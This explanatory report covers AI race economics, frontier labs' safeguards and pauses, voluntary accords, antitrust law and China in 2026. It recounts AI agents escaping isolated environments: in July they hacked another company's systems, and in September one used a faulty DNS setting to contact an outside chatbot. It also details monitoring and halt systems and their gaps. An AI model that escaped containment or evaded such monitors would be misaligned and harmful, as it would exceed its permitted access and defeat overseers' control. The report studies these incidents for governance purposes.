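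In a long race, the benefits along the way matter more than the prize, and companies may be too careful. In one of the model's examples, each round brings a benefit of 4 to share, and safety costs each company 1. Two safe companies each keep 1 per round, while two unsafe ones each get 2 before losses from setbacks. If the chance of a setback is below about half and nobody penalizes unsafe companies, the unsafe pair earns more. Han and colleagues therefore suggest encouraging risk-taking in some long races, though harm to the public would again weaken the argument.

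To use the model to decide whether a rule is needed, a regulator would first have to judge whether AI companies are in a short or long race and how likely a setback is.

The model also includes a simple form of enforcement, in which an unsafe company that gets caught earns nothing for that round. In a short race this has almost no effect, because the company loses only a small benefit and can still win the prize. A penalty would have to threaten the prize to change the company's choice. The European Commission's power to ask for an AI model's withdrawal comes closer to that than California's fines do.

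## Can a company hold itself back by its own technical safeguards?

A company can test, monitor or delay its models without waiting for a law. By the end of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were doing all three. Such measures can make a particular model less dangerous and can also weaken the incentive to hurry on to the next one, but a measure may do only one of these. For example, guarding a training run well makes it safer but doesn't reduce the company's incentive to finish first.

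### Tests that trigger safeguards

Most safety frameworks tie safeguards to the results of capability tests. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company doesn't release a model that reaches the "High" level of a dangerous capability until it has sufficiently reduced the risk. At the "Critical" level, the company also needs safeguards during development, even if it doesn't plan to release the model.

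Astra was the first model to reach the critical level for hacking abilities. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI concluded that Astra might be at this level and began to require monitoring whenever the model used tools. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the rating on September 1. Given the right tools and access, a model at this level can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step.

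OpenAI sets the thresholds, runs its own tests and judges whether the safeguards are good enough. Its Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, recommends what each model needs. Top management can approve or reject the recommendation, so the people with the final say also run the business. A board committee oversees the decision. Karnofsky says he felt pressure at Anthropic to conclude that its models were not too capable, which shows why this overlap could matter.

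Anthropic also sets safety goals and judges whether it has met them. In February 2026 it promised to get better at finding ways past its own filters on chemical and biological weapons. By January 1, 2027, its internal method had to match everyone in its bug bounty program, which pays outsiders to find weaknesses. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company's own assessment, reports that it met the goal on October 6, almost three months early. Anthropic keeps a public archive of goals it has completed or "meaningfully modified", so outsiders can see when it changes one.

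### Safety cases

With ordinary tests, a company looks for signs of danger and may go ahead if it finds none. A safety case requires more, because the company has to argue, with evidence, that the next step is safe enough. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, proposes that developers have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

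Suppose a company wants to show that a model can't reach the internet during training. It has two barriers, and each fails once in 100 attempts. If the failures are unrelated, the model gets past both only once in 10,000 attempts. But if half of each barrier's failures come from a flaw that both share, the model gets past both about once in 200 attempts. A good safety case would have to show that the barriers don't share such flaws.

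OpenAI had this problem in July. The internal software service its agents used to exchange messages also gave them a way to reach the internet.

OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star". It doubts that they can soon be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings behavior that is hard to predict. A weak safety case could do harm if managers treat it as proof of safety. OpenAI's early guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating practices and the investigation of incidents.

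### OpenAI's pauses in August and September

After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI stopped running frontier models on its research computers for any job that could execute code or use tools with access to the internet. It then let jobs resume one by one as they met stricter security rules, starting with safety research. The two-week pause it announced on August 18 applied to reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run remained on hold while staff ran smaller ones to look for misbehavior.

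OpenAI also expanded its monitoring. Detectors now inspect a model's internal activity for every token (a word or part of a word) it produces. They pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and written reasoning. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes. If the alert points to a likely breach of a critical security boundary, and staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the work.

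Fortune points out that a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect its real goals, according to research by Anthropic and others. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI said that the company knew of this risk and had designed its training to make models less likely to hide their intentions.

A month later, on September 20, a model got out again, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report. An agent working on a training task that involved searching for information exploited a faulty setting in DNS, the system that translates internet names into addresses, and sent a question to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began to investigate three minutes later. Staff stopped the job two and a half hours after that. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models until October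 1 and added blocks in two independent layers.

The isolation failed even though OpenAI had just strengthened it. But the monitoring worked, and the agent did little more than ask a question. In July, OpenAI was not monitoring the model involved, and its agents broke into another company's systems. The two incidents involved different tasks, so the comparison can't prove that the new monitoring prevented a worse outcome. It is still some of the best evidence that a company's own safeguards can make its models safer.

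### Three stages with different protections

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, 2026, describes the system that resulted from these incidents. 日本時事新聞 explains that OpenAI uses different protections at each stage of a model's life. Alignment here means training a model to behave as its developers intend.

| Stage | Where the model runs | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
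| Research | In an isolated environment with no internet connection | Isolation and monitoring |
| Use by staff | Outside isolation, with access to the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code | Alignment, filters and monitoring |
| Public release | In customers' hands | Alignment, filters and investigation of misuse afterwards |

At OpenAI, a model has to pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage. If the evidence isn't good enough, the company may stop training or hold back the release. Teams of its strongest models also keep trying to break out of the isolated environment so that staff can find the gaps first.

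OpenAI relies mainly on isolating its models during research because it doesn't think alignment alone can prevent harm yet. It describes the move from research to staff use as a large change in risk, since the model can then affect the systems OpenAI uses to build and run its products. A company in a hurry has a strong reason to make this move early, so its employees can use the model in their daily work.

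Outside testers examine OpenAI's most capable models before release. Outsiders depend more on the company's own disclosures to learn about incidents inside it. Any employee can propose that OpenAI make an incident public, and if people disagree, the Safety Advisory Group decides.

### Stopping a model in 35 seconds

OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that keeps track of every research job that runs a model, and can stop any of them. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署AI“控制室”* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains the steps:

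- The monitoring system sends Control Room the ID of a job that has to stop.
- When the job next asks the model for output, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission.
- If Control Room has marked the job as stopped, the software refuses the request.

This takes up to 35 seconds because the software stores each permission for a short time before checking again. The check happens in the system that runs the models, so it works even if a researcher's own program has no off switch. If Control Room breaks down, or someone disables or tampers with it, the frontier models in research produce no output until it works again.

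A faster switch helps only after someone has decided to use it. In September, two and a half hours passed between the start of the human investigation and the end of the job. If staff spent most of that time deciding what to do, Control Room alone would have saved little time. OpenAI has also dealt with that delay, at least for this kind of incident, by stopping work automatically when it detects that a model has reached the internet.

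The design makes it hard for a fault or a misbehaving model to disable the system. But the design can't restrain OpenAI, because the company decides which behavior is serious enough to stop a job and can rewrite the software.

### Embedded evaluators

Amodei (2026) reports in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, as its chief executive committed to do in September. OpenAI followed on November 16. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organizations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. OpenAI's rules for them cover secure work on site, conversations with employees, conflicts of interest, disputes and publication.

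Outsiders with access to a company's internal data and staff can learn things that its releases don't reveal. Anthropic invited METR to review its internal data and interview its staff. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). The researchers believed that much of the increase came from AI assistance.

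Publishing a figure like this also lets rivals see how fast Anthropic is moving. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, this openness helps companies slow down together, while in Armstrong's it can make a close race more dangerous. METR's finding can't show which effect is stronger.

Evaluators can check whether safeguards work as the company describes, but that doesn't give them the power to stop a model. Amodei wants a law to require embedded evaluators at every frontier company, and he would give the government the power to block training or release. Until there is such a law, a company that dislikes what the evaluators find can end the arrangement, unless its contract says otherwise.

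### Anthropic's delays

On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic was postponing the pretraining of its next model from November until at least January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, before a developer shapes the model's behavior. ABC News reported that the delay would last at least six weeks. Anthropic plans to use the time to improve security and alignment, and will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety by January.

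Unlike OpenAI's pauses, the decision didn't follow an accident. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that no security incident or credible concern about one prompted it. Anthropic had also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026).

Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research aimed at making future models more capable. The wait is meant to slow recursive self-improvement and keep it from reaching the point where models build their successors without human involvement. Amodei suggests that a law should set a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and let a government agency extend it.

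Outsiders would find it hard to check whether Anthropic keeps to the 14 days. Someone has to decide which models advance the frontier and which research counts as improving capabilities, and much research improves both capabilities and safety. An embedded evaluator could examine those decisions. Anthropic has described the wait as an experiment, so the company can end it at any time.

A 14-day wait also delays progress by less than 14 days, because researchers keep working with the old model in the meantime. If the new model would let them work twice as fast, they get as much done during the wait as they would have done in seven days with the new one, so the wait delays them by seven days. If the new model would make them only 25% faster, the delay would be less than three days.

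*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) estimates the effect with a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project. The table gives the median delay to two milestones.

| Measure | Full automation of AI research | Automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

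These figures are very uncertain. The estimates for the longer wait assume that it starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in a model, which Lifland calls generous. Anthropic's wait applies only to models that advance the frontier.

By the same method, the six-week delay in pretraining postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The delay has so little effect because the rest of Anthropic's research continues. ABC News reports that Amodei considers six weeks "substantial" because American companies usually trail one another by a few months at most, and their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to 12 months. If Anthropic had a three-month lead, a six-week stop to all progress would use up half of it. The disagreement is largely about how much a late start on one large training run delays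 everything else.

Neither estimate measures how much safer the next model will be, which depends on what Anthropic does with the six weeks. A short delay could help a lot if staff use it to fix a flaw that would have let a model escape, or not at all if they find no better methods.

### Who would notice if a company stopped?

A company can cancel any of these measures on its own, but it would find some harder to drop quietly than others.

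| Measure | Who would probably notice |
|---|---|
| Capability tests | Staff, outside testers and readers of the company's safety documents |
| Safety cases | Staff, and the public if the company publishes them |
| Central halt system | Staff who run or monitor models |
| Embedded evaluators | The evaluators, immediately |
| Waiting periods and training delays | Staff, and evaluators with access to the company's records |

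Embedded evaluators therefore make the other promises more credible. A rival that can't see inside Anthropic can't tell whether the 14-day wait is happening, so it has little reason to slow down in response. If METR confirmed the wait, the rival could at least be sure that it wasn't alone in holding back.

### Do the measures weaken the incentive to race?

Most of the safeguards burden the company that adopts them without restricting its rivals. OpenAI, for example, won't charge customers for the computing power its monitoring uses, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. A competitor without such monitoring can use the same amount of computing power for research or serving customers. Lotz reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have acknowledged that slowing down for safety puts a company at a competitive disadvantage.

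Good safeguards can also become a reason not to slow down. According to Axios, Anthropic said in August that its guardrails prevented the kind of misaligned behavior that might require a pause like OpenAI's. The claim may have been true, and it also fits Gan's finding that racing companies respond to better safety methods by going faster.

Anthropic will wait 14 days by itself, but its chief executive suggests that everyone should wait 60 to 90 days, four to six times as long. The difference gives a rough idea of how much competition matters. If 14 days is about as long as Anthropic thinks it can wait alone, it would accept a longer wait only under a common rule. But Anthropic may want to try a short wait first, and a company can propose a strict law that it doesn't expect to pass.

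Anthropic had listed its shares on November 19, and they rose by 15.9% on the day it announced the delay, ABC News reports. By contrast, AI stocks had fallen after the calls for slower development in September. One day's trading is weak evidence of how investors view delays, since other news also affects share prices, and investors may have judged that six weeks wouldn't cost Anthropic much. But the rise does suggest that a listed company can announce some delays without losing value.

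### The race to the top

Amodei has a broader argument for why one company's safeguards could change the behavior of others. He calls it the "Race to the Top", and it was part of the reason for founding Anthropic. In Amodei's account, a careful company can influence the industry in three ways:

- Other companies can adopt its technical safety methods once it has published them.
- Its responsible practices attract talented people, so its competitors have to match them.
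- Its detailed analyses of risk help the public to oversee AI companies.

Amodei says the aim is to show that responsible practices are possible and to use market pressure to spread them, rather than "rushing to build safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI". For example, when people join Anthropic because of a particular practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

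He also admits a "real tension". A leading company has more power to raise other companies' standards, but "being ahead also accelerates the field". He says Anthropic has tried to balance the two for six years and has made many mistakes. He believes its record supports the strategy, and says it has often given up revenue or a large part of its lead for its mission.

In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that by competing to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, Anthropic encourages its rivals to speed up as well as to copy its safety practices. He considers even the best of those practices "woefully inadequate", so he thinks their spread doesn't justify the added speed. If the best practices are too weak to prevent a catastrophe, getting every company to adopt them sooner won't prevent one either.

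Amodei says in a footnote that a company that is behind can still lead a race to the top, but less powerfully. Mowshowitz takes this as a reason why Anthropic doesn't need to be first. Whether it does depends on how much influence a company loses by being second, and neither writer gives a figure.

Mowshowitz likes the recruitment method but worries that it could mislead companies. An applicant who wants to fit in at Anthropic may praise a practice without caring much about it, and a rival could then overestimate the practice's importance. He also disputes Anthropic's record of sacrifice. He thinks the company sometimes does the right thing to its own detriment, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes has no choice because of circumstances.

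### What rivals have copied

Safety frameworks are the clearest case of a practice that spread, since eleven other companies followed Anthropic in adopting them. But Anthropic did not find these frameworks reassuring enough to keep its promise to pause.

OpenAI brought in embedded evaluators about two months after Anthropic had committed to them. Anthropic's example can't be the only reason for this apparent second success. The White House Accord had recommended similar steps in between, and OpenAI had its own reason after the Hugging Face breach. METR and another research group, Redwood Research, had already investigated that incident and published independent reports.

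Pauses have spread less easily. Anthropic didn't follow OpenAI in August. When it delayed a training run three months later, it presented this as its own decision, and the delay covers a different stage of training. Axios noted in August that neither company was stopping. It is too early to tell whether anyone will copy Anthropic's 14-day wait.

A company can publish a framework or give evaluators access without delaying a model, but a pause almost always causes a delay. The race to the top may therefore work best for safeguards that cause little delay. Recruitment might still help spread the slower ones if enough researchers refused to work for a company that wouldn't pause, but Amodei doesn't say which practices have spread because of recruitment.

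### Should one company stop?

Some critics think Anthropic should do far more without waiting for its rivals. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calculates how much time the 14-day wait could gain. If six more generations of models separate us from an AI that nobody can stop, six waits add up to 84 days, assuming no progress happens during them. If researchers kept working with the old model during the waits, and each new model doubled their speed, the gain would be only 42 days.

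Häggström's main objection is moral. He notes that Amodei supports a longer wait but won't adopt it unless competitors do the same. Häggström thinks anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay or avoid that outcome, whatever others do. He supports the SURA ("Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness") proposal. The writer Scott Alexander argued against it in November 2026, and Mowshowitz and Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, wrote replies defending it.

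Amodei argues that stopping is neither feasible nor desirable. He thinks that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the technology will bring great benefits, and that companies can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. OpenAI has also argued that a company holding back alone can lose ground to its competitors, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). In its October policy paper, OpenAI called for the companies to act together and for governments to change the companies' incentives.

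The disagreement is partly about whether stopping would prevent the danger or only change who causes it. If a rival would build the same system a few months later, a company that stops delays the danger by those months and loses its influence over what happens next. Stopping could achieve much more if it persuaded governments to act, which is the aim of the "raise awareness" part of SURA. The economic models of the race leave out this political effect, and no frontier developer has tested it.

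Lifland is less critical of Anthropic's measures than Häggström. He calls the 14-day wait "non-negligible" and useful practice for longer waits, and he supports mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators. But he thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than America's lead over China. He therefore wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and try hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China were determined to race regardless, he would resume development, but only as fast as necessary to avoid losing.

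## Can companies slow down together without a law?

Companies that refuse to slow down alone could promise one another to slow down together. AI developers have signed several joint promises since 2023, and researchers have scored how well the companies kept two of them.

### The promises of 2023 and 2024

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments at the White House. Among other things, they promised to let outside experts test their models, to protect model weights from theft, and to report publicly on what their models could do. Eight more companies joined in September 2023, and Apple became the sixteenth in July 2024 (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions*, 2024).

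In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the eight commitments into a detailed scoring guide and applied it to what the 16 companies had made public. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was about 53%. Companies did especially badly on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

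A company that describes its security in detail may help thieves, so some of the companies that scored zero may have good protection. But without those details, outsiders can't tell whether a company has kept its promise. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies disclose how they meet each commitment, in a form that others can verify.

In May 2024, 16 companies, including the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Each company promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in February 2025, and to decide for itself and state what level of risk it would consider intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or release a model at all if it couldn't keep the risk below that level.

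Twelve companies had published frontier safety frameworks by late 2025. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored them on 65 criteria based on risk management in safety-critical industries. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that combined the best practices from all twelve frameworks would have scored 52%. Almost none of the frameworks specified a level of capability at which the company would pause development, which is the part of the Seoul promise most likely to delay a company.

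These scores measure what companies wrote, so a company may be more or less careful in practice than its framework suggests. The criteria are also demanding for such a young industry.

Nobody could penalize a company for breaking the Seoul commitments. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking them by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro without publishing details of its safety tests. Google replied that it was meeting its commitments, and the dispute ended there.

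Such promises are often called soft law. The Federation of American Scientists' *How AI’s Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers* (2026) argues that soft law was never meant to be permanent, and that relying on it indefinitely leads to "a decade of voluntary commitments and no enforceable accountability".

### From the employees' statement to the company heads

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that companies could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then grow too fast for people to understand or control. They wrote that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing AI development, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

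The signatories included Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, so some of those in charge felt unable to slow down alone. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, commented that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". John Schulman, chief scientist of the startup Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved. Ilya Sutskever, who runs Safe Superintelligence, thought pacing would work only if it was international, and that doing it badly could make things worse.

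In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on September 12, Amodei (2026) went further and called for slower progress. He gave two reasons: AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors, and the Hugging Face breach had shown what a group of misaligned agents could do. He feared that within six to 12 months, a more capable group could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers. He thought that spending an extra year or two on alignment research could greatly reduce the danger.

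Amodei proposed three steps, which companies and governments need not take in order:

- Each frontier developer brings in embedded evaluators, who check whether it keeps its promises.
- Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed itself only to the first step, because the others depend on other companies and governments.

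Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that Musk, Altman and Hassabis all endorsed the essay within nine hours. Musk's support was the most surprising, since he had stayed out of earlier industry-wide calls for a slowdown. Hassabis said the direction was right but the details needed work. None of the three set a date or a speed for a slowdown.

The company heads also had a political reason to speak up. Congressional elections were 51 days away, some legislators wanted to act against AI immediately, and Senator Bernie Sanders was pushing for a forced pause. Berkowitz suggests that publicly putting safety first may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on someone else's terms. The companies therefore had something to gain from an agreement that satisfied the public without slowing them much, though their warnings may still have been sincere.

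### The Accord

On September 29, President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia. The document is two pages long, including a page of signatures. Trump had ordered federal agencies that day to use the term "super intelligence" for all AI. Kanchwala (2026) notes in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* that the term appears only in the accord's title.

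The signatories agreed that companies training and releasing frontier models should have four layers of control and audit. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes each layer.

| Layer | Task |
|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and keep it from entering computer systems in unintended ways |
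| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems |
| Outside auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls work |
| Independent committee of the board | Oversee the people responsible for the other layers, receive their reports and make sure the company fixes problems |

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices for safety. They wrote that it may make sense to turn these steps into law over time, but that they were committed to them anyway.

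The Accord has no penalties and no limit on how fast companies develop AI, and press accounts mention no deadlines. Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, reports that the signatories had already adopted several of the practices, so the Accord may have changed little for some of them. Outside auditing is the layer likely to add the most, because it could find problems that a company's own staff have missed or ignored. According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, the New York Times reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

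Trump called the Accord "morally binding", praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing" and promised not to "stifle" the technology. His adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, while Amodei told reporters it was only "a start". Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) reports that the administration was considering giving the Accord legal force. Trump also suggested that a committee could oversee the industry, but Kanchwala reports that its membership and powers were unclear.

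A voluntary agreement has some advantages over a law. The companies signed this one less than three weeks after their heads called for slower development, far faster than Congress usually acts. They can also change its standards as the technology changes. And an agreement can prepare the way for a law by showing which practices are feasible.

### One company's restraint and a common rule

In Gan's model of three racing companies, much of their speed comes from the commercial prize. Gan used the model to calculate what happens if only one company slows down. At the start, all three use 50% of their computing power for capability research, and the chance of catastrophe is 75%.

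| Capability research at the company that slows down | Rivals' response | Chance of catastrophe if only one company slows down | Chance if all three do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |

In each case, one company's restraint achieves less than a third of what a common rule would, mainly because the other two companies create two-thirds of the original danger. If they didn't react, a company that almost stopped would reduce the chance of catastrophe only to about 61%, by Gan's formulas. But they slow down somewhat because they have one fewer serious competitor, which lowers the chance to 57%.

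Rivals don't always respond this way. If a company slows down only slightly, the response depends on how much the prize is worth compared with what each company keeps even if it loses. With three companies, the rivals also slow down if the prize is worth more than three times that amount, and speed up if it is worth less.

In this model, a promise among the companies to keep to the pace of the common rule would not hold. At that pace, another month of delay reduces the danger too little to be worthwhile for a company deciding alone. Each company would therefore gain by speeding up again, even if the others kept their word.

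### Why audits don't slow companies down

Gan also applied the model to the Accord and concluded that it will not slow the race. Each company can still choose how much computing power to use for capability research, and it gains as much from finishing early as it did before.

Audits could still reduce the danger if they led companies to do more safety work. By Gan's formulas, if every company raised the share of computing power it uses for safety from 5% to 25% and kept capability research at 50%, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 46%. But racing companies would respond as they do to better safety methods, by doing more capability research. They would raise it to 75%, taking the computing power from customers, and the chance of catastrophe would fall only to 54%. Under a common rule with the same share for safety, it would be 4%.

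A fall from 75% to 54% would still be large, but the Accord may not achieve even that, because it doesn't require companies to spend more on safety. On the other hand, the model leaves out auditors' most direct work, finding problems such as faulty network settings and ignored warnings. Fixing these can prevent accidents however fast companies are moving.

### When voluntary commitments work

Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2022) reached a more hopeful conclusion in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*. They started from the model of a race that Han and colleagues had used in 2019 to study regulation, and let companies choose whether to sign an agreement to act safely. Only companies that sign the agreement and then break it are punished, either by their peers or by an institution.

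In a short race for a large prize, this arrangement produced good outcomes at every level of risk. When everyone gains from being careful, companies sign the agreement and keep to it because they would lose a lot by breaking it. When the risk is low enough for them to gain from moving fast, they can stay out, whereas a law that punished all risk-taking would hold them back. As in the earlier model, "good" refers mainly to what the competitors earn, so harm to the public would strengthen the case for a mandatory rule.

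The result depends on the punishment being large enough to change who wins. As a made-up example, suppose an unsafe company moves 1.5 times as fast as a safe one. If the punishment slows it to 1.3, it still wins. It loses only if the punishment takes away more than 0.5. If punishing its rival also slows the safe company by 0.1, the punishment has to take away more than 0.6.

Someone must also notice the breach before the race is over and be willing to act on it. The Accord meets none of these conditions by itself. It sets no punishment, and an auditor who finds a broken promise reports to the company's own board.

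In Gan's model, companies choose their speed once and can't respond when another breaks its promise, so promises fail. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a company can punish its rival by racing again. But this punishment harms everyone, because it brings back the danger that the agreement was meant to prevent.

The government has milder options, such as refusing contracts to a company that broke its commitments. Its export controls on Anthropic's models show that it can put heavy pressure on a developer without a new law. But officials could also use such powers for unrelated reasons, and a company that expects this may not trust them to enforce an agreement fairly.

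### Competition law

Antitrust law forbids many agreements between competitors, and an agreement to develop products more slowly could be one of them. Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support.

In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the US Supreme Court rejected a safety argument for restricting competition. The society had banned its members from competing on price, arguing that low bids would lead to poor and dangerous work. The Court ruled that competitors can't justify such a restriction by claiming that competition itself is harmful. AI companies that agreed to slow down because racing is dangerous would be making much the same claim.

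Companies can break these laws without fixing prices. In 2021 the European Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel emissions better than the law required. An agreement to limit AI would be meant to hold back a dangerous technology rather than one that protects the public. But it would still restrict technical development, and a court would have to decide whether the difference between the technologies matters.

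Safety standards are easier to defend under antitrust law. American courts judge qualifying joint research and standard-setting case by case, weighing the benefits against the harm to competition. Gan suggests that the law could treat standards for safety and for the pace of research differently from agreements on prices or output, but adds that because the model leaves out prices and customer demand, it can't be used to prove that an exemption would be harmless. A law firm that Gan cites says the Accord's regular meetings may raise antitrust concerns, even though the Accord's commitments concern safety controls rather than speed.

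The Justice Department is unlikely to sue companies over meetings that the president asked for, but customers, state governments and European authorities could still bring cases. The Defense Production Act offers one form of protection without new legislation. It allows the federal government to sponsor voluntary agreements between competitors, and gives those who follow them a defense against antitrust claims. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used it in 2020 to let companies coordinate supplies of medical equipment during the pandemic. Nobody has tested whether a slowdown in AI development would qualify.

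A company can also slow down on its own and hope that its rivals follow. This is legal as long as the companies have not agreed to it, but without an agreement, none of them can count on the others to slow down.

### Verification

Each company in an agreement has a reason to cheat. If all of them slow down equally, their relative positions stay the same, so a secret advance is worth as much as it was before. In Gan's model, three evenly matched companies each have a 33% chance of winning the prize. By the model's formula, a secret six-month lead raises a company's chance to 44%, and a one-year lead raises it to 55%.

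Amodei thinks embedded evaluators are essential to any agreement on pace. He compares them to the supervisors that bank regulators sometimes place inside banks. Evaluators who attend meetings and see internal records could notice a forbidden training run soon after it started.

Deciding what evaluators should measure is harder. Counting chips isn't enough because, like computing thresholds, it would miss some advanced models. Evaluators could test capabilities directly, but a company may not know how capable a model is until after training it. Before the Accord, Berkowitz noted that it was unclear whether the company heads even agreed on what "slow" meant.

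The Accord's outside auditors do little to solve this problem because their task is to check safety controls, not speed. The Accord also doesn't require companies to publish the results, as Gan points out. An audit that only the company's board can read gives its rivals no assurance. Companies could change this by letting auditors share a short confirmation with the other signatories, without revealing technical secrets.

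### Companies outside the agreement

Amazon and Microsoft did not sign the Accord, although Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the White House lunch. Smaller developers such as Thinking Machines and Safe Superintelligence, whose leaders had signed the employees' statement, did not sign the Accord either. If the signatories slowed down, these companies could use the time to catch up and could hire researchers who wanted to work faster.

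An agreement can be useful without including every company. A company that is a year behind can't overtake the leaders during a three-month delay, so a short slowdown may only need to include the companies near the front. The longer the slowdown lasts, the more companies the agreement has to cover.

The signatories could put pressure on outsiders. Nvidia, which sells chips to much of the industry, could refuse to supply a company that ignored the limit, and Google could refuse to rent it computing power. But when competitors agree to cut off another company, antitrust law may treat the agreement as an illegal boycott. A government can avoid that problem by requiring every company to obey the same limit, which is one of the best arguments for a law.

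### Chinese developers

No Chinese company signed the Accord, and Amodei accepts that this limits how far American companies can slow down. Berkowitz reports that Amodei wrote that if democracies slow down by more than their lead, Chinese projects will pull ahead and create a significant security risk. If, hypothetically, American companies were nine months ahead and halved their speed while Chinese companies kept theirs, the lead would be gone after 18 months.

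If American companies slowed down, Chinese developers might slow down too, to the extent that they progress by learning from American models. But a slowdown would still leave less time to respond if China made an unexpected advance. Sacks and others in Silicon Valley concluded in September that slowing down would let America's adversaries catch up.

The Trump administration has sent mixed signals about working with other countries. At a summit in India in February 2026, its delegation promoted "the rejection of global governance", according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). In May, Trump said that he and China's president, Xi Jinping, had "talked about possibly working together for guardrails". Salvador (2026), in *President Trump’s AI Leadership is winning support*, an article for a pro-Trump institute, describes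 this as a major step toward agreements with China, though Trump's own words are more tentative.

China's government says it wants international rules for AI. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a world AI cooperation organization and warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. Chinese officials also object to American limits on chip exports, which they see as an attempt to hold their country back. From that point of view, China has little reason to join a slowdown designed to preserve America's lead.

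In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, also signed voluntary safety commitments similar to those made in Seoul, organized by an industry alliance. The commitments covered testing and transparency but, like the Accord, set no limit on the pace of development. Berkowitz saw no sign in September that anyone in China was reconsidering that pace.

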